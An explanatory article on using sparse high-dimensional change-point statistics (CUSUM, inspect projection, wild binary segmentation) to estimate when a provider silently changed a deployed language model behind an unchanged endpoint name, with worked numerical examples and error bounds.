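# Dating a silent change in a deployed AI model with sparse high-dimensional change-point methods

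## What does it mean to date a silent change in a deployed model?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, mostly run on their providers' computers. Customers send prompts to an endpoint, an address where a provider serves one named model. The provider can change the system behind that address at any time and keep the same name. A silent change is an unannounced change in what the service returns. Dating it means using a series of measurements of the output to estimate when the change took effect.

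Dating a silent change is a problem in change-point analysis, the branch of statistics that looks for the points at which the distribution of time-ordered measurements changed. Yu (2020), in *A review on minimax rates in change point detection and localisation*, traces the field to the Second World War, when a request from the Navy led to the study of sequential testing, which manufacturers soon found uses for. The simplest version of the problem involves a single quantity, but a language model's output yields hundreds of numbers at a time, and an update may shift only a few of them. The relevant theory is therefore the more recent work on sparse changes in high-dimensional data.

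### Who needs the date

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, name developers, researchers and regulators as the people who count on an endpoint staying the same. (An API is the interface through which other software calls a model.)

When an application starts to fail, its developer wants to know whether the application or the model is at fault. Dates can settle this quickly, since a model change that took effect on Tuesday cannot explain errors that began on Monday. Providers sometimes update a model without changing its endpoint, and *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) is about how developers should govern such updates. Dates also help separate overlapping faults. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained of worse answers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to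 a lower default for reasoning effort from 4 March, a caching bug from 26 March and an added instruction in the system prompt (the text that precedes every conversation) from 16 April. Each change affected a different part of the traffic, and together they looked like one broad, inconsistent decline. The first change was not silent, because Anthropic had explained it to users inside the product.

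If a model is updated in the middle of a study, the data come from two different systems. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) treats this as a general threat to any inference that compares runs of a closed model. The harm depends on how precisely the researcher can date the update. In *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026), a team gave OpenAI's GPT models the same materials-science task over 18 months and saw the error shift within a day, at an endpoint change on 20 November 2024. That date is precise enough to place every run clearly before or after the change. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), the web version of xAI's Grok 4 gave scores between 10 and 92 on one test prompt in October 2025, and scores of 70 to 75 two weeks later, with no documented version change and no movement in the API's scores. The change could have happened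 at any time in the two weeks between the sessions.

A regulator relying on a safety assessment of a particular model needs to know whether the provider still serves that model. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine companies that sell access to their own models and found none that publishes enough for an outsider to check. A statistical estimate of when the model changed can show the day from which the published results may no longer describe the service, but it can't show that the assessed model and the served model were ever the same.

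### What can change behind an unchanged name

Abraham and Bucknall sort changes by the layer at which they happen. Model-layer changes alter the weights, the learned numbers that define a model. Examples are further training, distillation (training one model to imitate another) and quantization (storing the weights at lower numerical precision, which saves money). System-layer changes leave the weights alone. The provider instead edits the system prompt, replaces a safety classifier, or alters document retrieval, the available tools, the routing of requests or the computing budget for each answer. At the surface layer, the chatbot and the API may behave differently under the same name, or the provider may swap models partway through a conversation. Chauvin and colleagues add changes to the underlying hardware and software, such as the set of graphics processors in use and the low-level programs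 that do the arithmetic on them. They also list malicious changes, such as a backdoor planted in the model.

They do not try to tell these causes apart, reasoning that any systematic difference in output can break an application or a replication. A date inferred from outputs alone also cannot identify what caused the change, though it narrows the search for the cause.

Part of the difficulty is that a model's name can stay the same when the model changes. An alias is a name that the provider points at whichever version is current, while a pinned snapshot is supposed to always refer to one fixed version. According to Abraham and Bucknall, the alias deepseek-chat stayed the same through ten releases in nineteen months, but those releases were documented and therefore not silent. Chauvin notes in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that the hosting company Together AI also publicly announced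 its decision to send requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one. A pinned name offers less protection than it seems to, because only the provider vouches for it, and a new system prompt or classifier can take effect under the same name without any visible sign.

### Detection, localisation and live monitoring

Deciding whether a change has occurred and estimating when it occurred are separate tasks. Verzelen, Fromont and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Change-Point Detection and Localization*, use "detection" for testing whether the series contains a change and "localisation" for estimating its position. Not all authors use "detection" this way. Yu applies it to the conditions under which the date can be estimated accurately, and treats testing as a further topic.

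Much of the work on language-model endpoints detects changes without dating them. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) sample an endpoint once at the start and again later, then test whether the model is the same. A detected change could have happened at any time between the two samples.

Live monitoring, which statisticians call online or sequential analysis, is used to detect whether a model has changed, rather than to date the change. A monitor updates a statistic after every reading and raises an alarm the first time the statistic crosses a threshold. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, recommends this approach for answering the question "Has the system's behavior changed?" about deployed models. A low threshold causes many false alarms, while a high one causes a long detection delay, the time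 between the change and the alarm. Either way, the time of the alarm is a poor estimate of the time of the change. Saha and Ramdas (2025), in *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization*, point out that a user can conclude from a true alarm only that something changed earlier.

Offline analysis begins when the record is complete, so it can weigh every candidate date against all the readings from before and after the change. Most of the theory of sparse high-dimensional changes that bears on dating is offline, and the natural practice is to reanalyze the stored readings after an alarm. However, offline guarantees assume that the record's length was fixed in advance, which isn't true when an alarm ends the record. Saha and Ramdas developed confidence sets for records that end this way.

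### The basic model

The standard starting point is the model in *High-dimensional changepoint estimation via sparse projection* (Wang and Samworth, 2016). An observer records $n$ readings, one at each time step, and each reading is a list of $p$ output statistics, called coordinates. "High-dimensional" means that $p$ may be about as large as $n$, or larger.

Up to the change, every reading equals one fixed list of averages plus random noise. After it, every reading equals a different fixed list plus noise of the same kind. The change point $z$ is the number of the last reading before the switch. (Saha and Ramdas count from the first reading after it, which is $z+1$ here.) Subtracting the old list of averages from the new one gives the jump vector $\delta$. Its Euclidean length $\lVert\delta\rVert$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is the jump size. In symbols, with $X_t$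 for the reading at time $t$, $\mu$ for the old averages and $W_t$ for the noise,

$$X_t = \mu + W_t \quad (t \le z), \qquad X_t = \mu + \delta + W_t \quad (t > z).$$

Three more quantities affect how hard the problem is. The noise level $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a single coordinate when nothing has changed. The sparsity $k$ is the number of coordinates whose average changes, and the interesting case is when $k$ is much smaller than $p$. The short-side share $\tau = \min(z, n-z)/n$ is the fraction of the record on the shorter side of the change. It is one half for a change in the middle and close to zero for a change near either end.

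The basic model also assumes that the noise is normally distributed and independent across coordinates and readings, and that there is no slow drift. Outputs of a real service can violate all of these assumptions, but the method is easiest to understand when they hold.

### A CUSUM by hand

Take a single coordinate and ten readings:

3, 2, 4, 3, 5, 1, 6, 5, 6, 7.

The first six average 3 and the last four average 6, so the change point is $z = 6$ and the short-side share is 0.4. To find the date without knowing it, split the record after each candidate $t$ in turn and compare the average after the split with the average before it. The raw difference is not a fair comparison, because an average of one or two readings is much noisier than an average of five. Its variance is $\sigma^2 n / (t(n-t))$. Multiplying the difference by a weight that cancels this factor gives the CUSUM statistic (short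 for "cumulative sum"),

$$C(t) = \sqrt{\frac{t(n-t)}{n}}\,\bigl(\text{average after } t - \text{average up to } t\bigr),$$

whose noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ at every candidate date. For the ten readings it works out as follows.

| Candidate $t$ | Average up to $t$ | Average after $t$ | Difference | Weight | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 4.33 | 1.33 | 0.95 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 4.63 | 2.13 | 1.26 | 2.69 |
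| 3 | 3.00 | 4.71 | 1.71 | 1.45 | 2.48 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 5.00 | 2.00 | 1.55 | 3.10 |
| 5 | 3.40 | 5.00 | 1.60 | 1.58 | 2.53 |
| **6** | **3.00** | **6.00** | **3.00** | **1.55** | **4.65** |
| 7 | 3.43 | 6.00 | 2.57 | 1.45 | 3.73 |
| 8 | 3.63 | 6.50 | 2.88 | 1.26 | 3.64 |
| 9 | 3.89 | 7.00 | 3.11 | 0.95 | 2.95 |

The CUSUM peaks at 6, the true change point. The unweighted difference is largest at 9, where the "after" side is a single high reading. An analyst who skipped the weight would therefore have dated the change three readings late.

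We would expect a peak at the change with other numbers too. A split that comes too early puts some old readings in the "after" group, and one that comes too late puts some new readings in the "before" group. Either way, the two averages move closer together. Wang and Samworth give the exact curve for a series without noise. Its absolute value rises until $z$ and then falls, and for a single coordinate with jump $\delta$ its maximum is $|\delta|\sqrt{z(n-z)/n}$. Noise can move the observed peak away from $z$. A downward jump makes the CUSUM negative, so in practice one looks for its largest absolute value.

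You can also find the same date by fitting a flat line to each side of every possible split and keeping the split with the smallest total squared error. One flat line through all ten readings leaves a squared error of 33.6, and separate lines for the first six and last four leave 12. The reduction, 21.6, is the square of 4.65. Verzelen and colleagues note that the two procedures always agree for a single change.

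### The running example

The calculations from here on use one imaginary record. An auditor sends the same probe prompts to an endpoint every hour for 90 days, which makes $n = 2{,}160$ readings. A separate model converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and the auditor averages the hour's embeddings into one. Each embedding has $p = 768$ coordinates, as in the small open embedding model from Google that Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues (2025) describe in *EmbeddingGemma*. Chauvin and colleagues similarly queried commercial endpoints hourly with a fixed prompt for their work on log-probabilities, and the monitor in *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) sends fixed queries to a black-box model at each time point and averages the embedded responses to each query.

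The auditor rescales every coordinate so that its noise level is $\sigma = 1$. The provider silently changes the model halfway through, after the 1,080th reading ($z = 1{,}080$). Ten coordinates move ($k = 10$), and the jump size is 0.5. If the ten share the jump equally, each moves by $0.5/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.16. That is less than a sixth of the coordinate's hour-to-hour noise, too small to see in a plot of the raw readings.

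Averaging over 45 days on each side helps a good deal. The weight at the midpoint is $\sqrt{540}$, about 23.2, which raises the noise-free CUSUM of each affected coordinate to about 3.7, against noise with a standard deviation of 1. That would be strong evidence if the auditor were watching only one coordinate, but there are 768 coordinates and 2,159 candidate dates, and the auditor does not know which ten coordinates moved. By chance alone, roughly a dozen of the 758 unaffected coordinates will reach 3.7 somewhere in the record, each peaking at a meaningless date. Someone who knew which ten moved, and in which direction, could add them into a single series with a jump of 0.5 and a noise-free peak of about 11.6, far above what noise produces.

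## How do estimators find the date when only a few of many measurements move?

The auditor in the running example does not know which ten coordinates moved and must decide how to combine 768 CUSUM curves.

One option is to test each coordinate separately against a threshold. With so many curves, the threshold has to be about 5 to keep the chance of a false alarm anywhere in the record near 5%. The noise-free CUSUM of each of the ten affected coordinates is only 3.7, so most of them would never cross it. Those that did would each suggest a slightly different date. Cho and Fryzlewicz (2016), in *Multiple-change-point detection for high dimensional time series via sparsified binary segmentation*, warn that matching up such dates afterwards may be hard in high dimensions, and examine all the curves together instead. This can reveal a shift that is too small to see in any one coordinate, which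 Liu, Gao and Samworth (2019), in *Minimax rates in sparse, high-dimensional changepoint detection*, call borrowing strength.

### Sums, maxima and thresholds

A small example with four coordinates and eight readings shows how much the choice of combination matters. After the fifth reading, the mean of coordinate 1 rises by 2 and the mean of coordinate 2 falls by 2. The other two coordinates contain only noise.

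| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Coordinate 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Coordinate 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Coordinate 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Computing the CUSUM of every coordinate at every candidate date gives a matrix with four rows and seven columns. Two ways of reducing each column to a single number appear below it.

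| Candidate $t$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate 1 | 1.87 | 2.04 | 3.10 | 3.54 | 3.47 | 2.86 | 1.34 |
| Coordinate 2 | −1.60 | −1.63 | −2.56 | −3.54 | −4.02 | −4.08 | −2.67 |
| Coordinate 3 | 0.13 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 1.77 | 0.46 | 0.61 | −0.13 |
| Coordinate 4 | 0.27 | −0.41 | −0.18 | −0.71 | 0.18 | 0.41 | −0.27 |
| Largest absolute value | 1.87 | 2.04 | 3.10 | 3.54 | 4.02 | **4.08** | 2.67 |
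| Sum of squares | 6.2 | 8.0 | 17.2 | **28.6** | 28.4 | 25.4 | 9.0 |

The maximum puts the change at 6 and the sum of squares puts it at 4, and both are wrong. The example is contrived to produce these errors, though neither is unusual. The maximum uses only coordinate 2, and including coordinate 1 would have made the estimate earlier. The sum of squares uses both, but it also includes coordinate 3, whose fifth reading happened to be high.

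In the running example, 758 of the 768 coordinates in the sum don't change. If none changed, the squared CUSUMs would add up to about 768 at any given date, with a standard deviation of 39. The change adds 135 at the true date. This peak is noticeable but too broad to date the change well, because a hundred hours earlier the expected sum is only 23 lower, while the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of about 25. The maximum also dates the change poorly, because it uses only the coordinate with the highest curve. That will probably be one of the ten affected coordinates, but it moved by only 0.16.

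Cho and Fryzlewicz show in simulations with 1,024 readings that the average of the CUSUMs and their maximum can each fail to find the date. The simulated changes are in the variance and correlation of a series rather than its mean, but the lesson also applies to changes in the mean. When one of two series changed at the midpoint, both rules found the date. After 98 series that never changed were added, the average peaked far from the true date, but the maximum still found it. In another simulation, half of 100 series changed near the hundredth reading, and the maximum failed while the average worked, because strong correlation between later readings produced large CUSUMs at dates when nothing had changed.

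Their own rule, a thresholded sum, worked in both cases. It adds up only the CUSUMs that exceed a threshold. In the toy matrix, counting only CUSUMs larger than 2 gives sums of squares of 25.0, 28.2 and 24.8 at dates 4, 5 and 6, and the peak moves to the true date. Liu and colleagues use a more refined version,

$$\sum_{j=1}^{p} \bigl(C_j(t)^2 - \nu_a\bigr)\,\mathbf{1}\{|C_j(t)| \ge a\},$$

where $C_j(t)$ is the CUSUM of coordinate $j$, scaled to noise level 1, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The constant $\nu_a$ is the average square of a standard normal variable that has exceeded $a$ in size, so noise that gets past the threshold adds nothing on average.

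The right threshold depends on $k$, the number of coordinates that moved. Liu and colleagues set it high for very sparse changes and lower it as $k$ grows. Once $k$ reaches $\sqrt{p \log\log(8n)}$, they drop the threshold and use the plain sum. In the running example, that happens at about 42 of the 768 coordinates, so an update that shifted 100 would need no threshold.

Their statistic tests whether a change exists but does not locate it. *Efficient sparsity adaptive changepoint estimation* (Moen, Glad and Tveten, 2023) adapts it to estimate the date. Because $k$ is unknown, the method tries 1, 2, 4 and so on up to roughly $\sqrt{p \log n}$, and finally $p$. Each value has its own threshold and penalty, and the method subtracts the penalty from the thresholded sum. If $k$ is too small, the threshold is so high that it removes real signal, and if $k$ is too large, the penalty may exceed the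 signal. The method keeps the best score across these values for each candidate date, then estimates the change point as the date with the highest score.

Other methods rank the coordinates instead of fixing a threshold. Cho (2016), in *Change-point detection in panel data via double CUSUM statistic*, uses the data to divide the coordinates into two groups at every candidate date. Yan, Zhuang and Feng (2026), in *Analytically Calibrated Upper L-Statistics for High-Dimensional Mean Change-Point Testing*, add up the largest few squared CUSUMs at each date. The result ranges from the maximum, when only one is kept, to the full sum, when all $p$ are kept. They run one scan with a fixed number of coordinates and another with a fixed proportion, and take the date from whichever scan gives the smaller p-value.

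### The inspect algorithm

All of these rules discard the signs of the CUSUMs, but the signs carry information. If coordinate 1 rises and coordinate 2 falls at one date, their CUSUMs should show the same pattern with opposite signs at neighbouring dates too. Wang and Samworth's algorithm, inspect ("informative sparse projection for estimation of changepoints"), uses this information. It gives every coordinate a signed weight, adds the weighted coordinates into one series, and dates the change in that series.

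Projection adds the coordinates with weights $a = (a_1, \dots, a_p)$, scaled so that their squares sum to 1. Under the basic model, the projected series then has noise level $\sigma$ for any choice of weights, but its jump is $\lVert\delta\rVert\cos\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the angle between the weights and the jump vector $\delta$. The best weights therefore point along $\delta$, and the main task is to estimate that direction without knowing the date.

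**The CUSUM matrix.** The algorithm starts from the matrix $T$ of CUSUMs, with one row for each coordinate and one column for each candidate date. Without noise, the entry for coordinate $j$ at date $t$ is $\delta_j\gamma_t$, where

$$\gamma_t = (n-z)\sqrt{\frac{t}{n(n-t)}} \quad (t \le z), \qquad \gamma_t = z\sqrt{\frac{n-t}{nt}} \quad (t > z).$$

The curve $\gamma$ depends only on the date of the change and the length of the record, so all the coordinates share it. In the toy example, the noise-free first row is 0.80, 1.22, 1.64, 2.12, 2.74, 2.04, 1.34. The second row is the same with minus signs, and the other two are zero. All four rows are multiples of $\gamma$, so the noise-free matrix has rank one.

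The leading left singular vector of a matrix is the set of weights, with squares summing to 1, that makes the weighted sum of the matrix's rows as long as possible. For the noise-free matrix, the sum with weights $u$ is $(u\cdot\delta)\,\gamma$, which is longest when $u$ points along $\delta$. The leading left singular vector is therefore the jump direction, up to its sign, which does not affect the date. This direction is available before the date is known because every column of the noise-free matrix is a multiple of $\delta$.

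Real CUSUMs contain noise in every row, and the ordinary singular vector gives some weight to all of it. Allowing only $k$ non-zero weights would help, but there are about $2\times10^{22}$ ways to choose ten coordinates from 768, and the general problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. Wang and Samworth first rewrite the problem as a search for a rank-one matrix $M$ that has at most $k$ non-zero rows and lines up as closely as possible with $T$. They then relax both restrictions, replacing the rank condition with a limit on the nuclear norm of $M$, which is the sum of its singular values, and the limit on rows with a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The relaxed problem is convex, so an iterative algorithm can solve it without getting stuck at a merely local optimum.

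Limiting the sum of squared entries instead of the nuclear norm loosens the problem further and makes iteration unnecessary. The solution is to soft-threshold $T$ and rescale the result. Soft-thresholding shrinks every entry towards zero by $\lambda$ and sets entries smaller than $\lambda$ in magnitude to zero. The theoretical value of $\lambda$ is $2\sigma\sqrt{\log(p\log n)}$, which is 5.9 in the running example and would set a noise-free CUSUM of 3.7 to zero. Wang and Samworth find this value conservative and recommend $\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac12\log(p\log n)}$ in practice, which is 2.1 here.

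For the toy matrix the practical rule gives a $\lambda$ of about 1. Soft-thresholding removes coordinate 4 and nearly all of coordinate 3:

| Candidate $t$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate 1 | 0.87 | 1.04 | 2.10 | 2.54 | 2.47 | 1.86 | 0.34 |
| Coordinate 2 | −0.60 | −0.63 | −1.56 | −2.54 | −3.02 | −3.08 | −1.67 |
| Coordinate 3 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
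| Coordinate 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The leading left singular vector of this matrix is approximately (0.64, −0.76, 0.05, 0). The true direction is (0.71, −0.71, 0, 0), about six degrees away.

To estimate the date, the last step applies these weights to the original, unshrunk CUSUM matrix. The projected CUSUM is 2.4, 2.6, 4.0, 5.1, 5.3, 5.0, 2.9. Its peak, 5.3, is at position 5, the true change point, whereas coordinate 1 alone peaks one reading early and coordinate 2 alone peaks one reading late.

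### How well the projection works

Wang and Samworth simulated records with 500 readings and 1,000 coordinates, 30 of which moved after the 200th reading, and measured the angle between the estimated and true directions. The noise level was 1, and they averaged each figure over 100 records.

| Jump size | Convex relaxation | Soft-thresholding | No use of sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75.3° | 75.7° | 83.4° |
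| 1 | 60.2° | 61.7° | 77.2° |
| 2 | 32.1° | 34.4° | 57.1° |
| 3 | 19.7° | 21.7° | 47.4° |
| 5 | 7.7° | 10.2° | 35.2° |

The shortcut increases the angle by only a few degrees at any jump size, while ignoring sparsity increases it far more. At a jump size of 2, projection preserves 83% of the jump if the angle is 34.4° and 54% if it is 57.1°. None of the methods works well for small jumps. At a jump size of 0.5, even the slower method's angle is within 15° of a right angle, where the projected series would contain no jump.

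The running example also has a jump size of 0.5, but its record is more than four times as long as the simulation's. If the 30 coordinates in the simulation share the jump equally, each has a noise-free CUSUM of about 4 at a jump size of 2, close to the 3.7 in the running example. The running example's angle would probably still be worse than 34°, because only ten coordinates supply its signal.

A better estimate of the direction should also give a better estimate of the date. In a separate experiment, Wang and Samworth set every method to find exactly one change and compared the estimated dates. The case closest to the running example has 2,000 readings, 1,000 coordinates, a jump size of 0.8 and a change after reading 800. The figures are root mean squared errors, in readings, over 1,000 records.

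| Coordinates that move | inspect | Sum of squares | Maximum | Thresholded sum (Cho and Fryzlewicz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.1 | 42.6 | 14.4 | 178.3 |
| 32 | 12.5 | 40.6 | 38.2 | 58.7 |
| 100 | 17.0 | 40.0 | 47.3 | 75.8 |
| 1,000 | 31.0 | 39.9 | 91.0 | 111.2 |

If the true direction were known, the error would have been 7.8. The sum performs about equally badly at every sparsity because its accuracy depends only on the total jump size, while the maximum gets steadily worse as the same jump spreads over more coordinates. The thresholded sum did surprisingly poorly, but Wang and Samworth ran it with the settings suggested by Cho and Fryzlewicz, who proposed the method and devised those settings for a different kind of change. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the method is sensitive to its threshold than that thresholding itself works badly. A scan statistic that also accounts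 for sparsity came close to inspect, with errors of 8.3 and 16.9 in the first two rows.

### Why the proof splits the readings

In the version of inspect just described, the same noise influences the choice of weights and is then multiplied by those weights. The search for weights that make the CUSUM matrix look strong slightly favours any noise that happens to resemble a change. The projected noise is therefore no longer normally distributed, and Wang and Samworth found it difficult to analyse.

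Their proof avoids this by estimating the direction from the odd-numbered readings and the date from the even-numbered ones. Once the odd readings have fixed the weights, the projected even readings are independent and normal with noise level $\sigma$, as in a one-coordinate problem. If the change is strong enough, the estimated direction is very likely within 30 degrees of the true one, so the projected jump keeps at least 87% of its size. The noise in the projected CUSUM is also very likely to stay below a known bound at every candidate date, which keeps the peak close to the change.

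Splitting weakens the signal because each step uses only half of the record. In the running example, the noise-free peak would fall from 11.6 to 8.2 even with perfect weights. Wang and Samworth recommend using all the readings for both steps in practice, but their single-change guarantee covers only the split version.

### When there is more than one change

A 90-day record may well contain several silent changes. Binary segmentation, the traditional method for finding them, estimates one change from the whole record, splits the record there, and repeats the search on each part. *Wild binary segmentation for multiple change-point detection* (Fryzlewicz, 2014) shows that the first step can fail badly. In one example, a series of 300 readings changes level at 130, 150 and 170, and the jump at 150 offsets the other two. The CUSUM over the whole series peaks near 100 and misses all three changes,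 but the CUSUM over only readings 101 to 200 finds the change at 150. A provider that ships an update and withdraws it a few days later could create a similar problem.

Another difficulty is that different updates may move different coordinates. Wang and Samworth point out that the estimated direction can then blend several jump vectors and match none of them well.

Wild binary segmentation computes the CUSUM in many random intervals of the record, rather than only over the whole record, and takes the highest peak. If that peak exceeds a threshold, its date becomes an estimated change point. The search then continues separately before and after that date, using only intervals that lie wholly on one side so that it doesn't count the same change twice. With enough intervals, each change will very likely fall in at least one that contains no other change and has plenty of readings on both sides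 of it. When combined with inspect, the method estimates a new direction in every interval.

The number of intervals to draw depends on how close together the changes are. By Fryzlewicz's formula for a single coordinate, a record of 2,160 hourly readings needs about 700 intervals if changes are at least 30 days apart, and about 15,000 if they may be a week apart. He recommends 5,000 for records of up to a few thousand readings. According to *Detecting possibly frequent change-points* (2018), the method suits records with a small or moderate number of changes.

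Wang and Samworth tested the combination on 2,000 readings of 200 coordinates, with three changes that each moved 40 coordinates. With jump sizes of 0.6, 1.2 and 1.8, inspect found exactly three changes in 72 of 100 records when the changes affected the same coordinates, and in 71 of 100 when they had no coordinates in common. With jump sizes of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, it usually found only two.

*High-Dimensional Change Point Analysis for Temporally Dependent Data* (2026) applies sums, maxima and a combination of the two to random intervals. It then selects the shortest interval with a significant result instead of the one with the highest peak, because a short interval is less likely to contain a second change.

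### A rough date first, then a projection

*A General U-Statistic Framework for High-Dimensional Multiple Change-Point Analysis* (Liu and Liu, 2026) introduces U-PRA ("U-statistic Projection Refinement Algorithm"), which slides a window along the record instead of using random intervals. It compares the $G$ readings before each candidate date with the $G$ readings after it. The simplest version takes the difference between the two averages for each coordinate and multiplies it by $\sqrt{G}$. A rank-based comparison can replace this when the readings contain extreme values.

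At each date, the method uses only the coordinate with the largest difference. It finds the stretches of the record where that difference stays above a threshold, and takes the date of the peak in each stretch as a rough estimate of when a change happened. It sets the threshold by randomly reweighting the data to imitate a record without changes.

The refinement then recovers the information in the other coordinates. For each rough date, the method takes the readings between it and the neighbouring estimated changes and discards the first and last tenth of each segment, because the rough date may be slightly off and readings very close to it could belong to either side. It estimates the jump vector from the difference between the remaining readings on the left and right. It then drops coordinates with small estimated jumps and weights the others by their estimated jumps. The method adds up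 the weighted window comparisons at each nearby date and moves the estimate to the date with the highest total.

On the toy matrix, suppose the rough date is 6, where coordinate 2 has its largest CUSUM. With so few readings, it is enough to leave out one on each side of that date. The average of readings 1 to 5 and reading 8 differ by 2.2, −3.6, 0 and −0.2 in the four coordinates, so a threshold of 1 keeps the first two. We use 2.2 and −3.6 to weight their CUSUMs, which is a simplification, since U-PRA would use its window comparisons. The weighted sums are 20.5, 22.1 and 21.0 at dates 4, 5 and 6, so the estimate moves to 5.

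Liu and Liu tested the method on 600 readings of 200 coordinates, with normal noise and three changes that each moved five coordinates. They measured the largest distance from any true date to its nearest estimate, or from any estimate to its nearest true date. With a window of 80 readings on each side, that distance averaged 5.2 readings for the rough dates and 0.6 after refinement. It averaged 20.1 for inspect, but inspect reported too many changes in 36% of the records, and a single spurious change far from any real one makes this distance large. Liu and Liu attributed the difference to inspect's sensitivity to its threshold.

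The jump size in these simulations was about 2.5, five times that of the running example, and the rough step works less well for smaller jumps. With a window of one week on each side, each affected coordinate in the running example would be only 1.4 standard deviations above zero, compared with 3.7 for a CUSUM over the full 90 days. No single coordinate would stand out, so the projection would have no rough date to refine. Wider windows help, but each can contain only one change, so an auditor who uses them to find small shifts has to assume that the shifts are far apart.

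## How large must the change be, and how closely can it be dated?

Inspect can date a change accurately only if it first finds roughly the right direction for the jump. The main theorem that Wang and Samworth prove for a single change therefore has two parts, a condition on the strength of the change and a bound on the error in the date. The condition is

$$\frac{C\sigma}{\lVert\delta\rVert\,\tau}\sqrt{\frac{k\log(p\log n)}{n}} \le 1.$$

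When it holds, the estimated date $\hat z$ very probably satisfies

$$|\hat z - z| \le C'\,\frac{\sigma^2\log\log n}{\lVert\delta\rVert^2},$$

where the error is a number of readings. $C$ and $C'$ are constants that stay the same for every record, and the theorem does not give their values. It covers only the version of inspect that splits the readings.

### What the condition requires

The condition keeps the estimated direction within 30 degrees of the true one. Halving the size of the jump doubles the left-hand side, and returning it to its original value takes four times as many readings.

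The factor $k$ appears because the method has to estimate a weight for every coordinate that changes, and the errors in those weights add up. If the same total jump is spread over four times as many coordinates, the left-hand side doubles.

The logarithm appears because the coordinates that moved are unknown. Soft-thresholding works only if the threshold exceeds the largest CUSUM that noise produces in any coordinate at any date, and that maximum grows very slowly with $p$. In the running example, ten times as many coordinates would raise the left-hand side by only 12%.

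The position of the change matters more. The left-hand side is five times as large for a change a tenth of the way from one end of the record as for a change in the middle. Inspect estimates the direction from every column of the CUSUM matrix, and most columns contain little of the jump when the change is near an end. An auditor who reanalyses the record straight after an alarm has this problem. Waiting for more readings helps, because doubling the number taken since a recent change nearly halves the left-hand side.

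### Why the error does not depend on the number of coordinates

The error bound does not contain $p$, $k$ or $\tau$. Once the weights are good enough, the auditor has a single series with noise level $\sigma$ and a jump of at least $0.87\lVert\delta\rVert$. Dating a change in that series is equally hard whether it combines 20 coordinates or 20,000.

Wang and Samworth found the same pattern in simulations. In the records below, three coordinates changed, with a jump size of 0.8 and a noise level of 1. The figures are inspect's root mean squared errors, measured in readings.

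| Readings | 500 coordinates | 1,000 coordinates | 2,000 coordinates | Direction known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 18.4 | 10.0 |
| 1,000 | 8.4 | 9.5 | 10.8 | 8.1 |
| 2,000 | 8.6 | 8.1 | 9.3 | 7.8 |

Going from 500 to 2,000 coordinates raises the error by almost two thirds in the shortest records but makes little difference in the longest. The last column hardly improves after 1,000 readings, so a longer record helps mainly by improving the estimate of the direction.

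More data does not sharpen the date itself. Suppose an analyst knows exactly how the model changed and only has to decide whether it changed at noon or at four in the afternoon. Readings from before noon or after four look the same either way, so another month of them would not help. Only the four readings in between can help the analyst choose between the two times.

The best possible rule for choosing between two candidate dates $\Delta$ readings apart chooses wrongly with probability $\Phi(-\lVert\delta\rVert\sqrt{\Delta}/2\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. In the running example, this probability is 31% for dates four hours apart and 5% for dates 43 hours apart.

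Wang and Samworth turn this kind of comparison into a lower bound. If the jump is no larger than the noise level, no method can guarantee an average error below $\sigma^2/(16\lVert\delta\rVert^2)$ readings. The upper and lower bounds therefore agree on the scale $\sigma^2/\lVert\delta\rVert^2$, which is four readings in the running example. They differ by constants and a factor of $\log\log n$, which comes from searching over dates. Neighbouring candidate dates share nearly all their readings, so there are only about $\log n$ separate chances for noise to produce a false peak. The $\log\log n$ factor is 2.0 for the running example and would be 2.4 for ten years of hourly readings.

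The constant 1/16 is much smaller than the multiple found in simulation. Even with the direction known, the simulated error is 7.8 readings, about five times $\sigma^2/\lVert\delta\rVert^2$. The same multiple would give an error of about 20 hours in the running example.

The lower bound changes form for very small and very large jumps. For jumps smaller than about $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma/\sqrt{n\tau}$, the average error is a fixed share of the record, however long the record is. With 2,160 readings and a change a third of the way in, this threshold is about 0.05, a tenth of the jump in the running example. Once the jump is several times the noise level, the bound falls exponentially towards zero, and an estimator can usually find the exact reading where the change occurred.

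Other estimators come close to the same rate. The method in *A Bayesian framework for change-point detection with uncertainty quantification* (2025) is within a factor of $\log n$ of it. *Finite sample change point inference and identification for high-dimensional mean vectors* (Yu and Chen, 2017) studies the date at which the largest coordinate peaks. With the usual CUSUM weight, it proves an error of about $\sqrt{n}$ readings, up to logarithms. With a weight that favours the middle of the record, and under stricter side conditions, the error grows only logarithmically with $n$. The error again depends only logarithmically on the number of coordinates, but the maximum still relies on one coordinate at a time. Each affected coordinate in the running example moves by 0.16, so the error scale for a single coordinate is 40 hours instead of four.

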